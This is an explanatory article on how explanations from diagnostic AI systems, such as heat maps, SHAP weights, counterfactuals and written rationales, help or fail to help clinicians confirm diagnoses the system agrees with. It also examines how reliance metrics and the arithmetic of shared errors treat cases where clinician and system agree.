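# How explanations of automated diagnoses help clinicians confirm correct decisions

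## What diagnostic systems show clinicians and what counts as an explanation

A diagnostic system is software that proposes a diagnosis, or a probability of disease, for a patient. Many systems also display an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that shows the clinician why the system gave that output. It may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a ranked list of test results or a paragraph of reasoning.

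Suppose a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The doctor sees a shadow low in the right lung on his chest X-ray and writes down pneumonia. She then opens the output of the diagnostic system, which gives pneumonia a probability of 88% and shows a heat map over the X-ray, red where she saw the shadow. She and the software agree, so there is no apparent mistake to catch, although catching the software's mistakes is the usual reason given for showing clinicians explanations. She may still want to know whether the diagnosis is correct, since both could be wrong. Whether the heat map can help her with that depends largely on how it was generated.

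Diagnostic AI systems are now common in radiology and less common elsewhere. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% the year before, and 58% used it to help radiologists pick out features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census. The share is much lower among individual American physicians. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 17% used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers every use, including paperwork, and also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% reported at least one actual use. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of a US convenience sample, found that 61% of emergency physicians reported using AI tools in clinical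 work, but this figure also includes users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Inputs, outputs and who reads first

A diagnostic system may take in an image, a table of measurements, free text or some mixture. It usually outputs a label with a probability, or a mark on the image. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, defines detection software as software that marks, highlights or otherwise directs attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. Other products characterise a lesion that someone has already found. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, dates the first such product that the FDA accepted as a second reader, for breast MRI, to July 2017. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, counts 1,524 AI tools in medicine that the FDA had authorised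 by July 2026, 1,164 of them for radiology.

A heat map accompanies a system's output and explains where it came from. A box that detection software draws around a suspicious spot can look similar, but it is the output itself. Under the US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One of these, as the training provider CITI Program summarises them, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray system remains a device however good its explanations are.

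Hospitals can show clinicians the system's output before or after they make their own judgement, and the order affects what agreement means. In second reading, the clinician decides first and sees the output afterwards, as the doctor did with the X-ray, so there is a record of the initial diagnosis she reached without the system. In a system-first workflow, the output is available when she begins, so her agreement may only mean that she saw no reason to object.

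The order in which clinicians see the AI's opinion may affect their performance less than one would expect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI-first group did score 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group on the parts that asked for a final diagnosis and next steps. Seeing the system's opinion first also doesn't make clinicians accept it automatically. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists checked first readings that came either from a commercial system or from a colleague, and their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from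 the system.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

Suppose the system in the pneumonia case takes in blood tests as well as the X-ray, and the man's C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) is high, at 140 milligrams per litre.

Heat maps belong to a family called attribution methods, which give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. They dominate research on medical images: Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 37 of them used attribution. The commonest single method was Grad-CAM. An image-reading network turns the X-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score $y$ would rise if the values in grid $A^k$ rose slightly, and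 averages this over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The heat map is then

$$\max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right),$$

enlarged to the size of the X-ray. The grid may have as few as seven cells on a side, so the smooth outline of the red patch comes from the enlargement. The system has not traced the edge of the shadow.

Numerical weights serve the same purpose for findings in a table. The best-known method, SHAP, relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a simplified example, the system uses only two findings, the opacity on the X-ray and the CRP. It puts the probability of pneumonia at 30% with neither finding, 60% with the opacity alone, 50% with the CRP alone, and 88% with both. The opacity adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 38 if it comes after the CRP, and its Shapley value is the average, 34. The CRP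 adds 20 or 28, which averages to 24. The two values add up to 58 points, the full increase from 30% to 88%. The doctor sees them as two bars, with the longer one for the opacity.

Twenty findings have over a million combinations, so software often estimates the averages. It also needs values to stand in for findings treated as "not known". These typically come from other patients, and the weights change depending on which patients are chosen. Integrated Gradients, a related method, also needs stand-in values, called a baseline, and its weights depend on them too. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, using the median of 100 randomly chosen patients as the baseline.

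A surrogate tree is a small flow chart that imitates the system's behaviour for patients similar to the one being diagnosed. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, tested a version called AraucanaXAI, which generates artificial patients similar to the real one and builds a decision tree from them. The doctor would follow the man's path down the tree and read something like "if CRP is above 100 and the lower lung is opaque, then pneumonia". A related method, Anchors, gives a single rule. As long as the rule's conditions hold, the output is unlikely to change, even if the patient's other values do.

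Other methods show the doctor similar past cases. For example, the doctor might see the four earlier X-rays that are closest to the current one by the system's internal measurements, each with its confirmed diagnosis. Some networks use comparison to classify the image in the first place. ProtoPNet, for example, matches parts of an image against prototypes from training.

A counterfactual shows a hypothetical version of the patient, with the smallest change that would flip the system's output. For example, the system would not have proposed pneumonia if the man's CRP had been 15 and his right lung clear. For images, a generative network can produce a version of the X-ray without the shadow. The basic search does not require counterfactuals to make medical sense. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed counterfactuals from a heart-failure model to 15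 German clinicians. One cardiologist objected that a sodium value in them was incompatible with life, and worried that another counterfactual, with a higher haemoglobin, might prompt somebody to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

Explanations can also use clinical terms. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer of the network estimates named clinical features, such as consolidation (0.9) and pleural effusion (0.1), and the model bases its diagnosis on those estimates. A language model can also write a rationale that reads like a colleague's note. The rationale might be that fever, a high CRP and a right lower lobe opacity make bacterial pneumonia the most likely diagnosis, and that the normal heart size counts against heart failure. The model generates both the diagnosis and the rationale word by word, and this process does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced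 the diagnosis.

### Which explanations clinicians say they value

Clinicians comparing explanations of models that work on tables of measurements tend to favour simple weights. Twelve of the 15 clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed ranked the SHAP bar chart first, ahead of counterfactuals and an Anchors rule. They liked that it was quick. Most found the rule too limited because it named two laboratory values that any cardiologist would have checked anyway. However, each clinician saw only one example of each method, so the ranking may partly reflect the particular rule they were shown.

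Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients with all three types of explanation. Participants rated their agreement that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction on a scale from −2 to +2. Attribution scored highest at 0.54, followed by counterfactuals at 0.37 and rules at 0.30, but all three scores fall between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Eighteen of the 39 wanted several types together, and 30 preferred a list of the top few features to the full one.

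Participants in the study ranked the five findings they thought most indicative of high risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed 0.68 places on average, although nobody had asked them to dispute the prediction. So an explanation can change a clinician's reasons without changing the conclusion. The study did not measure whether the new reasons were better. An expert had also checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never saw an obvious false alarm.

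The ranking does not hold consistently for images. In the largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of attribution map. In a much smaller study, five gastroenterologists preferred named concepts to heat maps.

Results from Bergomi and colleagues suggest that these findings should carry little weight when a hospital chooses a system. Their 10 clinicians, specialists in infectious diseases or emergency medicine, each judged 10 real COVID-19 patients for whom a model had recommended either hospital or home. SHAP was again the favourite, more strongly among the infectious-disease specialists (72%) than among the emergency physicians (44%), many of whom liked the surrogate tree. The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if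 the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also agreed with the model in at least 36 of the 50 judgments where it was wrong (72%).

That is a lot of overreliance (following the system when it is wrong), but the explanations may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group without explanations. Every clinician saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, and the wrong ones seem to have been harder, borderline cases. A recommendation also counted as wrong simply because it differed from what the hospital had actually done. The result does show that clinicians can like an explanation, call it helpful and still accept a bad recommendation. Ud Din and colleagues found a similar gap across the imaging literature. Clinicians found explanations useful for their work in 20 of the 22 studies that measured this, but only two of the six studies that tested for uncritical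 acceptance of wrong outputs reported a benefit. Effects on diagnostic accuracy need to be tested in separate experiments.

### Faithful, plausible and medically correct

One cardiologist in Haas and colleagues' study praised the SHAP chart for its ranking of the laboratory values, saying, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The cardiologist was praising the explanation for being plausible, meaning that a clinician finds it convincing. An explanation is faithful if it shows what drove the system's output, and medically correct if its reasons are true of the patient and support the diagnosis. People easily confuse these properties because an ideal explanation would have all three.

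The example of the man with the cough shows how they can differ. Suppose he does have pneumonia, but it is behind the heart, where an X-ray shows it poorly, and the shadow low in his right lung is an old scar. Suppose also that the hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small marker in the corner of the image, and that the system has learned to associate the marker with pneumonia.

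A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful, because the system used the marker, but the doctor will find it absurd. A written rationale that cites the shadow on the right will convince her, because she saw that shadow too, but the system did not use it and it is not pneumonia. A rationale that cites a faint opacity behind the heart would be medically correct, but it would not convince her, because she cannot see the opacity, and it would not be faithful, because the system did not use it. The diagnosis is right in all three cases and the doctor agrees with it, but the explanation most likely to reassure her is wrong about both the system and the patient.

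Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility, which researchers can measure by asking clinicians. Bergomi and colleagues checked whether each explanation method reproduced the model's answer, and found that SHAP did so in all 50 cases and the surrogate tree in 48. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because SHAP's weights add up to the model's output by construction and a tree can reach the same answer using different information. For example, if nearly all the patients on the portable machine also had a high CRP, a tree that split on CRP would match the system almost every time without using the marker.

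Models that are interpretable by design avoid much of this problem, and Haas and colleagues recommend them over after-the-fact explanations where feasible. Bergomi and colleagues tested one such model, a Bayesian network, which computes its prediction from explicit probabilities linking the findings to the outcome. Its explanation was arguably the most faithful of the three in the study, but the clinicians rated it lowest for both understanding and usefulness, perhaps because a short training video had not prepared them to read it.

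## Confirming and correcting as two jobs of an explanation

If the doctor and the system both diagnose pneumonia, they are either both right or both wrong. If the doctor diagnoses pneumonia and the system answers "no pneumonia", one of them is right and the other is wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021), a study of how physicians handle advice from diagnostic systems, sets out these four cases in a table.

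| | Clinician's initial diagnosis is right | Clinician's initial diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Confirmation I: the advice reinforces a correct diagnosis | Disconfirmation I: the clinician should change her diagnosis and accept the advice |
| **System is wrong** | Disconfirmation II: the clinician should keep her diagnosis and discard the advice | Confirmation II: the worst case, because nobody notices the problem |

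Jussupow and colleagues name a desirable response only for the cells in which clinician and system disagree. For the other two, they describe the likely result, but the desirable responses are easy to infer. In Confirmation I, or true confirmation, the clinician should keep the diagnosis and start treatment. In Confirmation II, or false confirmation, she should reopen the question even if she doesn't yet know the right diagnosis, perhaps by ordering a CT scan or asking a colleague.

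Physicians who start with a correct diagnosis do not always keep it. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, part of a published exchange about how to count diagnostic errors, reports that in 3.9% of cases in one dataset, the physician and the AI both had the right diagnosis and the physician then switched to a wrong one. The researchers suspect that unrealistic explanations may have caused this.

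The table works for yes-or-no questions, but with more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the system can disagree and both be wrong. For example, she might diagnose pneumonia and the system might output heart failure when the man has a blood clot in his lung. Then neither keeping her diagnosis nor accepting the system's would help him.

### What the two uses are

A clinician at work knows only whether the system agrees with her, not which of the four cells her case falls in, so the definitions of confirming and correcting have to start from that agreement or disagreement.

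A clinician uses an explanation for correction to find out which diagnosis is wrong when hers and the system's differ. She uses an explanation for confirmation when there is only one candidate diagnosis, to judge whether the reasons for keeping or accepting it are good enough to act on. An explanation for confirmation also succeeds when it leads her to reopen a wrong diagnosis.

Both definitions concern what the clinician does with the explanation, so the same heat map can serve either purpose, or both in turn. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, but the system diagnoses heart failure and its heat map draws her attention to an enlarged heart she had overlooked. She uses the heat map for correction when she gives up her pneumonia diagnosis, and for confirmation if she then uses it to decide whether heart failure is right.

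"Confirming" can also mean two different activities. One is standing by one's own diagnosis because the system agrees with it. The doctor already has a view, the system's agreement is a new piece of evidence, and she needs the explanation to tell her what that evidence is worth. For this she has to learn something about the system. If it relied on the same shadow that convinced her, and the shadow is really an old scar, its agreement only repeats her mistake. (How far agreement should raise her confidence depends on how accurate both are and how often they make the same errors.)

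The other activity is checking a system's recommendation before accepting it. This is usual in a system-first workflow, where the clinician may have no diagnosis of her own. She mainly needs to learn something about the patient. If a rationale cites an opacity low in the right lung, she can look there and see whether it is present. Such a rationale may be useful even if it is not faithful, as long as what it cites is true and supports the diagnosis. An unfaithful rationale is much less useful for standing by a diagnosis she has already made, because it doesn't show whether the system's agreement is based on anything relevant.

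### What an explanation has to reveal in each cell

If the clinician is wrong and the system is right, the explanation has to point her to something she missed or misjudged, in a form she can verify. If she wrote "no pneumonia", a heat map over the faint opacity behind the heart might be enough. It hardly matters here whether the heat map faithfully reflects what the system used, because the opacity is evidence of pneumonia either way.

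If the clinician is right and the system is wrong, the explanation has to expose the fault in the system's grounds for its diagnosis. A heat map centred on the marker in the corner of the image would do this. A fluent rationale that left out the marker and cited plausible clinical findings would hide the fault, and might lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis. In this case, it therefore matters a great deal that the explanation is faithful to how the system reached its decision.

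To confirm a correct diagnosis, a clinician needs to see enough sound evidence for it to move on, without being falsely alarmed. A blurry heat map that extends onto the shoulder could worry her needlessly, especially if she does not know how coarse the underlying grid is.

False confirmation is the hardest case, because the doctor has to find a fault in reasoning she probably shares, and nothing prompts her to look for one. Jussupow and colleagues draw on the theory of naturalistic decision making, according to which people tend to keep a first impression when new data fit it and reason more carefully when they don't. They also cite research in which people became less vigilant with automated systems that usually perform well. Even a faithful explanation may seem to support the wrong diagnosis. If the doctor and the system have both mistaken the old scar for pneumonia, an accurate heat map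 will be red over the scar, where she expects it to be.

To help her, the explanation would have to show evidence against the diagnosis or information the system left out. A list of the inputs might reveal that the system never received last year's X-ray, which shows the same shadow. Most of the methods described earlier show only what favoured the output, so they are better at exposing absurd reasoning than at revealing a plausible mistake.

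Each of the four cells also divides in two, because the explanation can be right or wrong whether or not the diagnosis is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of heat maps and written explanations in medical imaging, allowed for errors in both the AI's predictions and its explanations for this reason. A bad explanation can make a clinician needlessly doubt a correct diagnosis, and a medically convincing one can remove doubt the clinician should have about a wrong diagnosis.

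### Confirmation bias, reassurance and trust

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice, or give extra weight to, evidence for what one already believes. A clinician can fall into it when she uses an explanation to confirm a diagnosis. She is testing the diagnosis, rather than only collecting support for it, if the explanation could have changed her mind. Suppose she is satisfied by a red patch over the shadow on the X-ray. That was a test if a red patch over the shoulder would have sent her back to the X-ray, but not if she would have dismissed it.

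*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) looked for this bias in pathology practitioners estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The closer the system's estimate was to a practitioner's first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the system's, even when both were inaccurate. Ignoring the advice would produce some of the same pattern, since a first estimate near the advice stays near it if unchanged. But a further analysis also linked this initial closeness to adopting the advice, and the researchers concluded that agreement with a flawed estimate produces false confirmation.

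Giving more weight to advice that is close to one's own estimate can be rational. If a competent pathologist estimates 40%, a system that outputs 90% is probably wrong. The bias is treating closeness as proof, since two estimates can be close because they share an error.

A clinician can feel reassured without having checked anything, so higher confidence after seeing a system's output isn't, on its own, evidence that she has confirmed a diagnosis. In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after they saw fictitious AI output. In everyday cases where the output was correct, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% and the doctors' confidence rose by 12.7 points. In the cases where it was incorrect, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, yet confidence still rose by 5.7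 points.

Trust is an attitude towards the system in general, whereas confirmation is a judgement about one diagnosis. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction between trust and reliance, which they define as behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser and reject a particular recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

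Trust ratings also predict behaviour rather poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings on a scale of trust and belief accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI system's advice. Participants tended to rate the system higher if they used its explanations more, and lower if they used the underlying evidence more. These are correlations, so checking the evidence may have reduced trust, or distrustful people may have checked more. Either way, a hospital that chose explanations by their trust ratings might pick ones associated with less checking.

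### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the doctor diagnoses pneumonia from the shadow on the X-ray, and the system reaches the same diagnosis mostly from the high CRP. The explanation can then only help her confirm her diagnosis, but it may still tell her quite a lot. If the system's reason is medically sound and different from hers, its agreement is stronger evidence than if it had relied on the same shadow. If its reason is irrelevant, the agreement is weak evidence. The doctor will probably be most pleased by an explanation that matches her own reasoning, even though it adds little further evidence for the diagnosis.

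People seem to care about reasons separately from conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. Three AI advisers answered each one. One recommended the decision the participant's values favoured but gave different reasons, another used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision, and the third matched both the decision and the values.

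When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the adviser that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the one that agreed only with their decision and 8 points more often than the one that agreed with both. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. Moral dilemmas often have no correct answer, so these results don't show that clinicians would or should choose the same way. In medicine, an adviser that agrees with a doctor's reasons may also make the same mistake.

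Two diagnoses can also match on the disease but differ on its severity. The doctor might write "mild pneumonia, treat at home" when the system's output is severe pneumonia. It makes sense to compare the diagnoses on whatever decides the next step. If severity determines whether the man goes to hospital, this counts as a disagreement and the doctor needs an explanation for correction, even though she could use the same explanation to confirm the disease. Percentages or scores may not match exactly, so researchers have to choose a threshold, preferably the one at which treatment changes.

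The doctor may also have no firm initial view. If she is torn between pneumonia and heart failure and the system diagnoses pneumonia, she has no diagnosis of her own to stand by, so she next checks the system's recommendation. But a study that requires an initial diagnosis will record her guess as one, and if she guesses at random between the two, her guess will match the system's diagnosis about half the time. Schemmer and colleagues asked for a confidence rating along with the initial diagnosis, which at least allows researchers to separate guesses from convictions.

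The marker from the portable X-ray machine is the most awkward case. The doctor and the system are both right about the pneumonia, so according to the table, she should keep her diagnosis. But a faithful heat map shows her that the system relied on the marker. What should she do?

She can no longer count the system's agreement as evidence of pneumonia, but she has no new reason to think that he doesn't have it. She should go back to her own evidence, and tell whoever runs the system about the marker, since the same shortcut will produce wrong answers for other patients. If she abandons the diagnosis instead, an accurate heat map has harmed this patient. One can't judge an explanation used for confirmation by a single case, because a heat map that exposes the marker is useless or harmful for this man but valuable for the next patient who has the marker and no pneumonia.

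### How measures of reliance treat agreement

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made an initial decision, saw the system's output and then made a final decision. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this gives eight possible paths. Each can be written as a three-digit code that shows whether the initial diagnosis, the system and the final diagnosis were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. For example, 011 means the clinician was wrong, the system was right, and she changed to the right diagnosis.

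The table follows an invented doctor through 100 patients and shows how researchers would classify each path. The traditional approach considers only the system's output and the doctor's final diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the doctor's initial diagnosis. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) do the same in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, where they want to measure how far a system dominates human judgement.

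| Path | Patients | Traditional approach | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 66 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 2 | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 000 | 6 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 101 | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
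| 100 | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 011 | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | 6 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

The doctor starts with 78 correct diagnoses and the system has 83. After seeing its output, she has 83 too.

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician ends up with the right diagnosis, out of those where she was initially wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps the right diagnosis, out of those where she was initially right and the system was wrong. Writing $n_{011}$ for the number of patients on path 011, and so on, the invented doctor scores

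$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{n_{011}}{n_{011}+n_{010}} = \frac{9}{9+6} = 60\%,$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{n_{101}}{n_{101}+n_{100}} = \frac{7}{7+3} = 70\%.$$

These calculations include only 25 of the 100 patients and exclude the 75 for whom the doctor and the system agreed from the start.

Now suppose a better explanation helps the doctor with those 75 shared diagnoses. She keeps all 68 of the correct ones instead of 66, and corrects five of the seven wrong ones instead of one. Her total number of correct diagnoses rises from 83 to 89, but her relative AI reliance is still 60% and her relative self-reliance is still 70%. If an experiment reported only these two measures, its results would show no difference between the explanations.

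Schemmer and colleagues deliberately left out initial agreement, where the person's first decision matches the AI's advice. If the final decision is also the same, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If the final decision differs from both, it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word. They regard that case as human–AI collaboration, which was beyond the scope of their work. These are good reasons to exclude initial agreement when measuring reliance, but they don't justify using the results as a general verdict on whether explanations help.

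Their measures work well for cases of disagreement. In their own 2023 experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, but did not significantly change relative self-reliance (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). So the explanations helped people accept correct advice but did not help them reject incorrect advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found that explanations did not improve any form of reliance among 274 participants, and that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice.

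A combined score can hide this asymmetry. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

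Other measures also exclude cases where the person and the system agree. The weight of advice, which researchers use for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves from her initial estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. If a pathologist's initial estimate and the system's advice are both 40%, the denominator is zero, so the weight is undefined. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI given that the two differ, and state that it cannot be defined when they agree.

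Guo and colleagues then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the human's recommendation and the AI's. The comparison shows how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. When both recommendations are the same, however, the ideal decision-maker has no choice to make. For the invented patients, it could reach at most 93 correct diagnoses, because both recommendations are wrong in the seven false confirmations. The framework therefore can't measure any benefit from reopening those cases.

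### Measures that keep the cases of agreement

The traditional approach counts every patient. The system was wrong about 17 of them, and the doctor ended with its wrong diagnosis for nine, so her overreliance is 9/17, or 53%. With the better explanation, it falls to 5/17, or 29%. This measure shows the improvement, but the label "overreliance" is misleading. For six of the original nine patients, the doctor had written down the wrong diagnosis before she saw the output, so the system failed to correct a mistake she had already made. For the other three, it led her to make one, and the 53% figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

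*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler measure, the error rate in agreement, which is the share of wrong diagnoses among those where the clinician's final diagnosis matches the system's. For the invented doctor this rate is 9/84, or 11%, and with the better explanation it is 5/82, or 6%. This measure comes closest to what a clinician would want to know about an agreed diagnosis, although it also mixes initial agreement with agreement she reached by switching to the system's diagnosis.

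The measure picks up differences that a simple count of agreements misses. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four medical studies. In an endoscopy study with 274 participants, final decisions matched those of a simulated AI system 81% of the time, and 11% of the matches were wrong. In a study of heart tracings with 21 participants, the figures were 79% and 27%. Agreement was almost the same, but an agreed diagnosis was more than twice as likely to be wrong in the heart-tracing study. That study was a harsh test, however, because participants were right only 56% of the time unaided and the researchers had made 40% of the explanations incorrect or not fully relevant.

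Campagner and colleagues also propose a broader score that uses changes in confidence. A case of true confirmation counts as a success if the clinician becomes more confident, and a case of false confirmation counts if she becomes less so, even if she keeps the wrong diagnosis. With $N$ patients in all, and arrows for rising and falling confidence, the score is

$$\frac{n_{011}+n_{101}+n_{001}+n_{111\uparrow}+n_{000\downarrow}}{N}.$$

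This is an attempt to measure what happens when the clinician and the system agree, but it can favour the wrong clinician. Suppose the invented doctor becomes more confident every time the system agrees with her. She gets credit for all 66 patients on path 111 and none of the six on path 000, so she scores (9 + 7 + 1 + 66 + 0)/100, or 83%. A more careful colleague makes the same diagnoses but becomes less confident about all six wrong ones on path 000. She becomes more confident about only 50 of the 66 correct ones on path 111, and her confidence in the other 16 does not change. She scores 73%, although she can tell when the agreement is mistaken and the first doctor cannot. The formula also gives no credit to a clinician who was already certain of a correct diagnosis and so could not become more confident.

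Campagner and colleagues correct the score for chance, and three of their four studies then score below zero, which is worse than chance. The correction assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall after each case. Confidence often stays the same, so some of these negative scores may result more from the assumption than from the clinicians' judgement.

The odds ratios of Cabitza and colleagues keep the agreed cases in a weaker sense. Their measure of automation bias compares how often a clinician gives up a right diagnosis for the system's wrong one with how often she holds on to it:

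$$\frac{n_{100}}{N-n_{100}}\cdot\frac{N-n_{101}}{n_{101}} = \frac{3}{97}\cdot\frac{93}{7}\approx 0.41.$$

A value below 1 means that the doctor keeps her own diagnosis more often than she switches to the system's. The 75 agreed cases count toward $N$, but what the doctor does with them doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio is 0.41 with either explanation.

Two percentages are more informative than any of these scores for judging how well an explanation supports confirmation: how many correct shared diagnoses the clinician keeps, and how many wrong ones she reopens. For the invented doctor, the better explanation raises the first from 66/68 to 68/68 and the second from 1/7 to 5/7. Counting only corrected diagnoses as reopened is strict, since ordering another scan would also be a good response. Researchers can calculate both percentages if they publish the counts for all eight paths. The lung-cancer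 study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* sorts physicians' decisions this way and reports results separately for experts and non-experts.

This is not yet common practice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten of the 22 studies took the traditional approach, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two followed Cabitza and colleagues. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the measures have had little testing on clinicians. Raees and Papangelis call for a common framework and suggest that it could cover the cases in which the initial human decision is right and the AI's advice is wrong, or the reverse. Such a framework would again leave out 75 of every 100 patients seen by the invented doctor.

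## What agreement should do to a clinician's confidence, and what it does

Three numbers determine how confident the doctor should be once the system agrees with her: her accuracy, the system's accuracy, and the share of patients they both get wrong.

### How likely an agreed diagnosis is to be right

Suppose a doctor and an automated system each judge whether a patient has pneumonia, and the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong about the patients she gets wrong than about anyone else. Then both are right for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of patients, and both are wrong for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Because the answer can only be yes or no, they also agree when both are wrong, which brings their total agreement to 71% of patients. They are right about 68/71 of those, or 96%.

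If both accuracies stay the same but the doctor and the system are both wrong for the same 10% of patients, then only the doctor is wrong for another 10% (20% minus 10%) and only the system is wrong for 5% (15% minus 10%). Both are right for the remaining 75%. They agree on 85% of patients and are right for 75/85 of those, or about 88%.

In general, if the doctor's error rate is $e_D$, the system's is $e_S$, and both are wrong in a share $q$ of cases, then

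$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{1-e_D-e_S+q}{1-e_D-e_S+2q}.$$

The doctor and the system agree more often in the second example (85% of the time instead of 71%), but each agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Shared errors also produce agreement, so it isn't necessarily a good sign when a hospital's radiologists nearly always agree with a new system.

This may be easier to see in terms of odds. Before the doctor sees the output, the odds that she is right are 4 to 1. With independent errors, the system agrees with 85% of her correct diagnoses and 15% of her wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7, to 23 to 1. With overlapping errors, it agrees with 94% of her correct diagnoses and 50% of her wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.9, to 7.5 to 1. She therefore most needs to know how often the system agrees with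 her when she is wrong, and she can't work that out from the system's accuracy.

These figures are averages over positive and negative diagnoses, whose accuracy can differ greatly when a disease is rare. Suppose only 5% of patients have pneumonia, and the doctor and the system still make errors independently, each at the same rate as before for both sick and healthy patients. When both answer "no pneumonia", they are right 99.8% of the time, but when both answer "pneumonia", they are right only 54% of the time, because there are many more healthy patients to misdiagnose.

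Agreement is stronger evidence that a diagnosis is right when there are more than two possible diagnoses. If there were five, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other four, an agreed diagnosis would be right 99% of the time. But real errors are not spread evenly. Doctors and software are both much more likely to mistake heart failure for pneumonia than to mistake a broken rib for it.

### Why they get the same patients wrong

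Errors can overlap even if neither the doctor nor the system influences the other, because some patients are harder to diagnose. Suppose a quarter of the patients are hard cases, in which the doctor is wrong 50% of the time and the system 45%. In the rest, the doctor is wrong 10% of the time and the system 5%. Overall, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 85%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong for 6% of all patients, twice the 3% expected if their errors were independent across all patients.

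An agreed diagnosis is then right 92% of the time on average, but 99% of the time in easy cases and only 55% in hard ones. So agreement is almost no use in the cases where the doctor most needs help.

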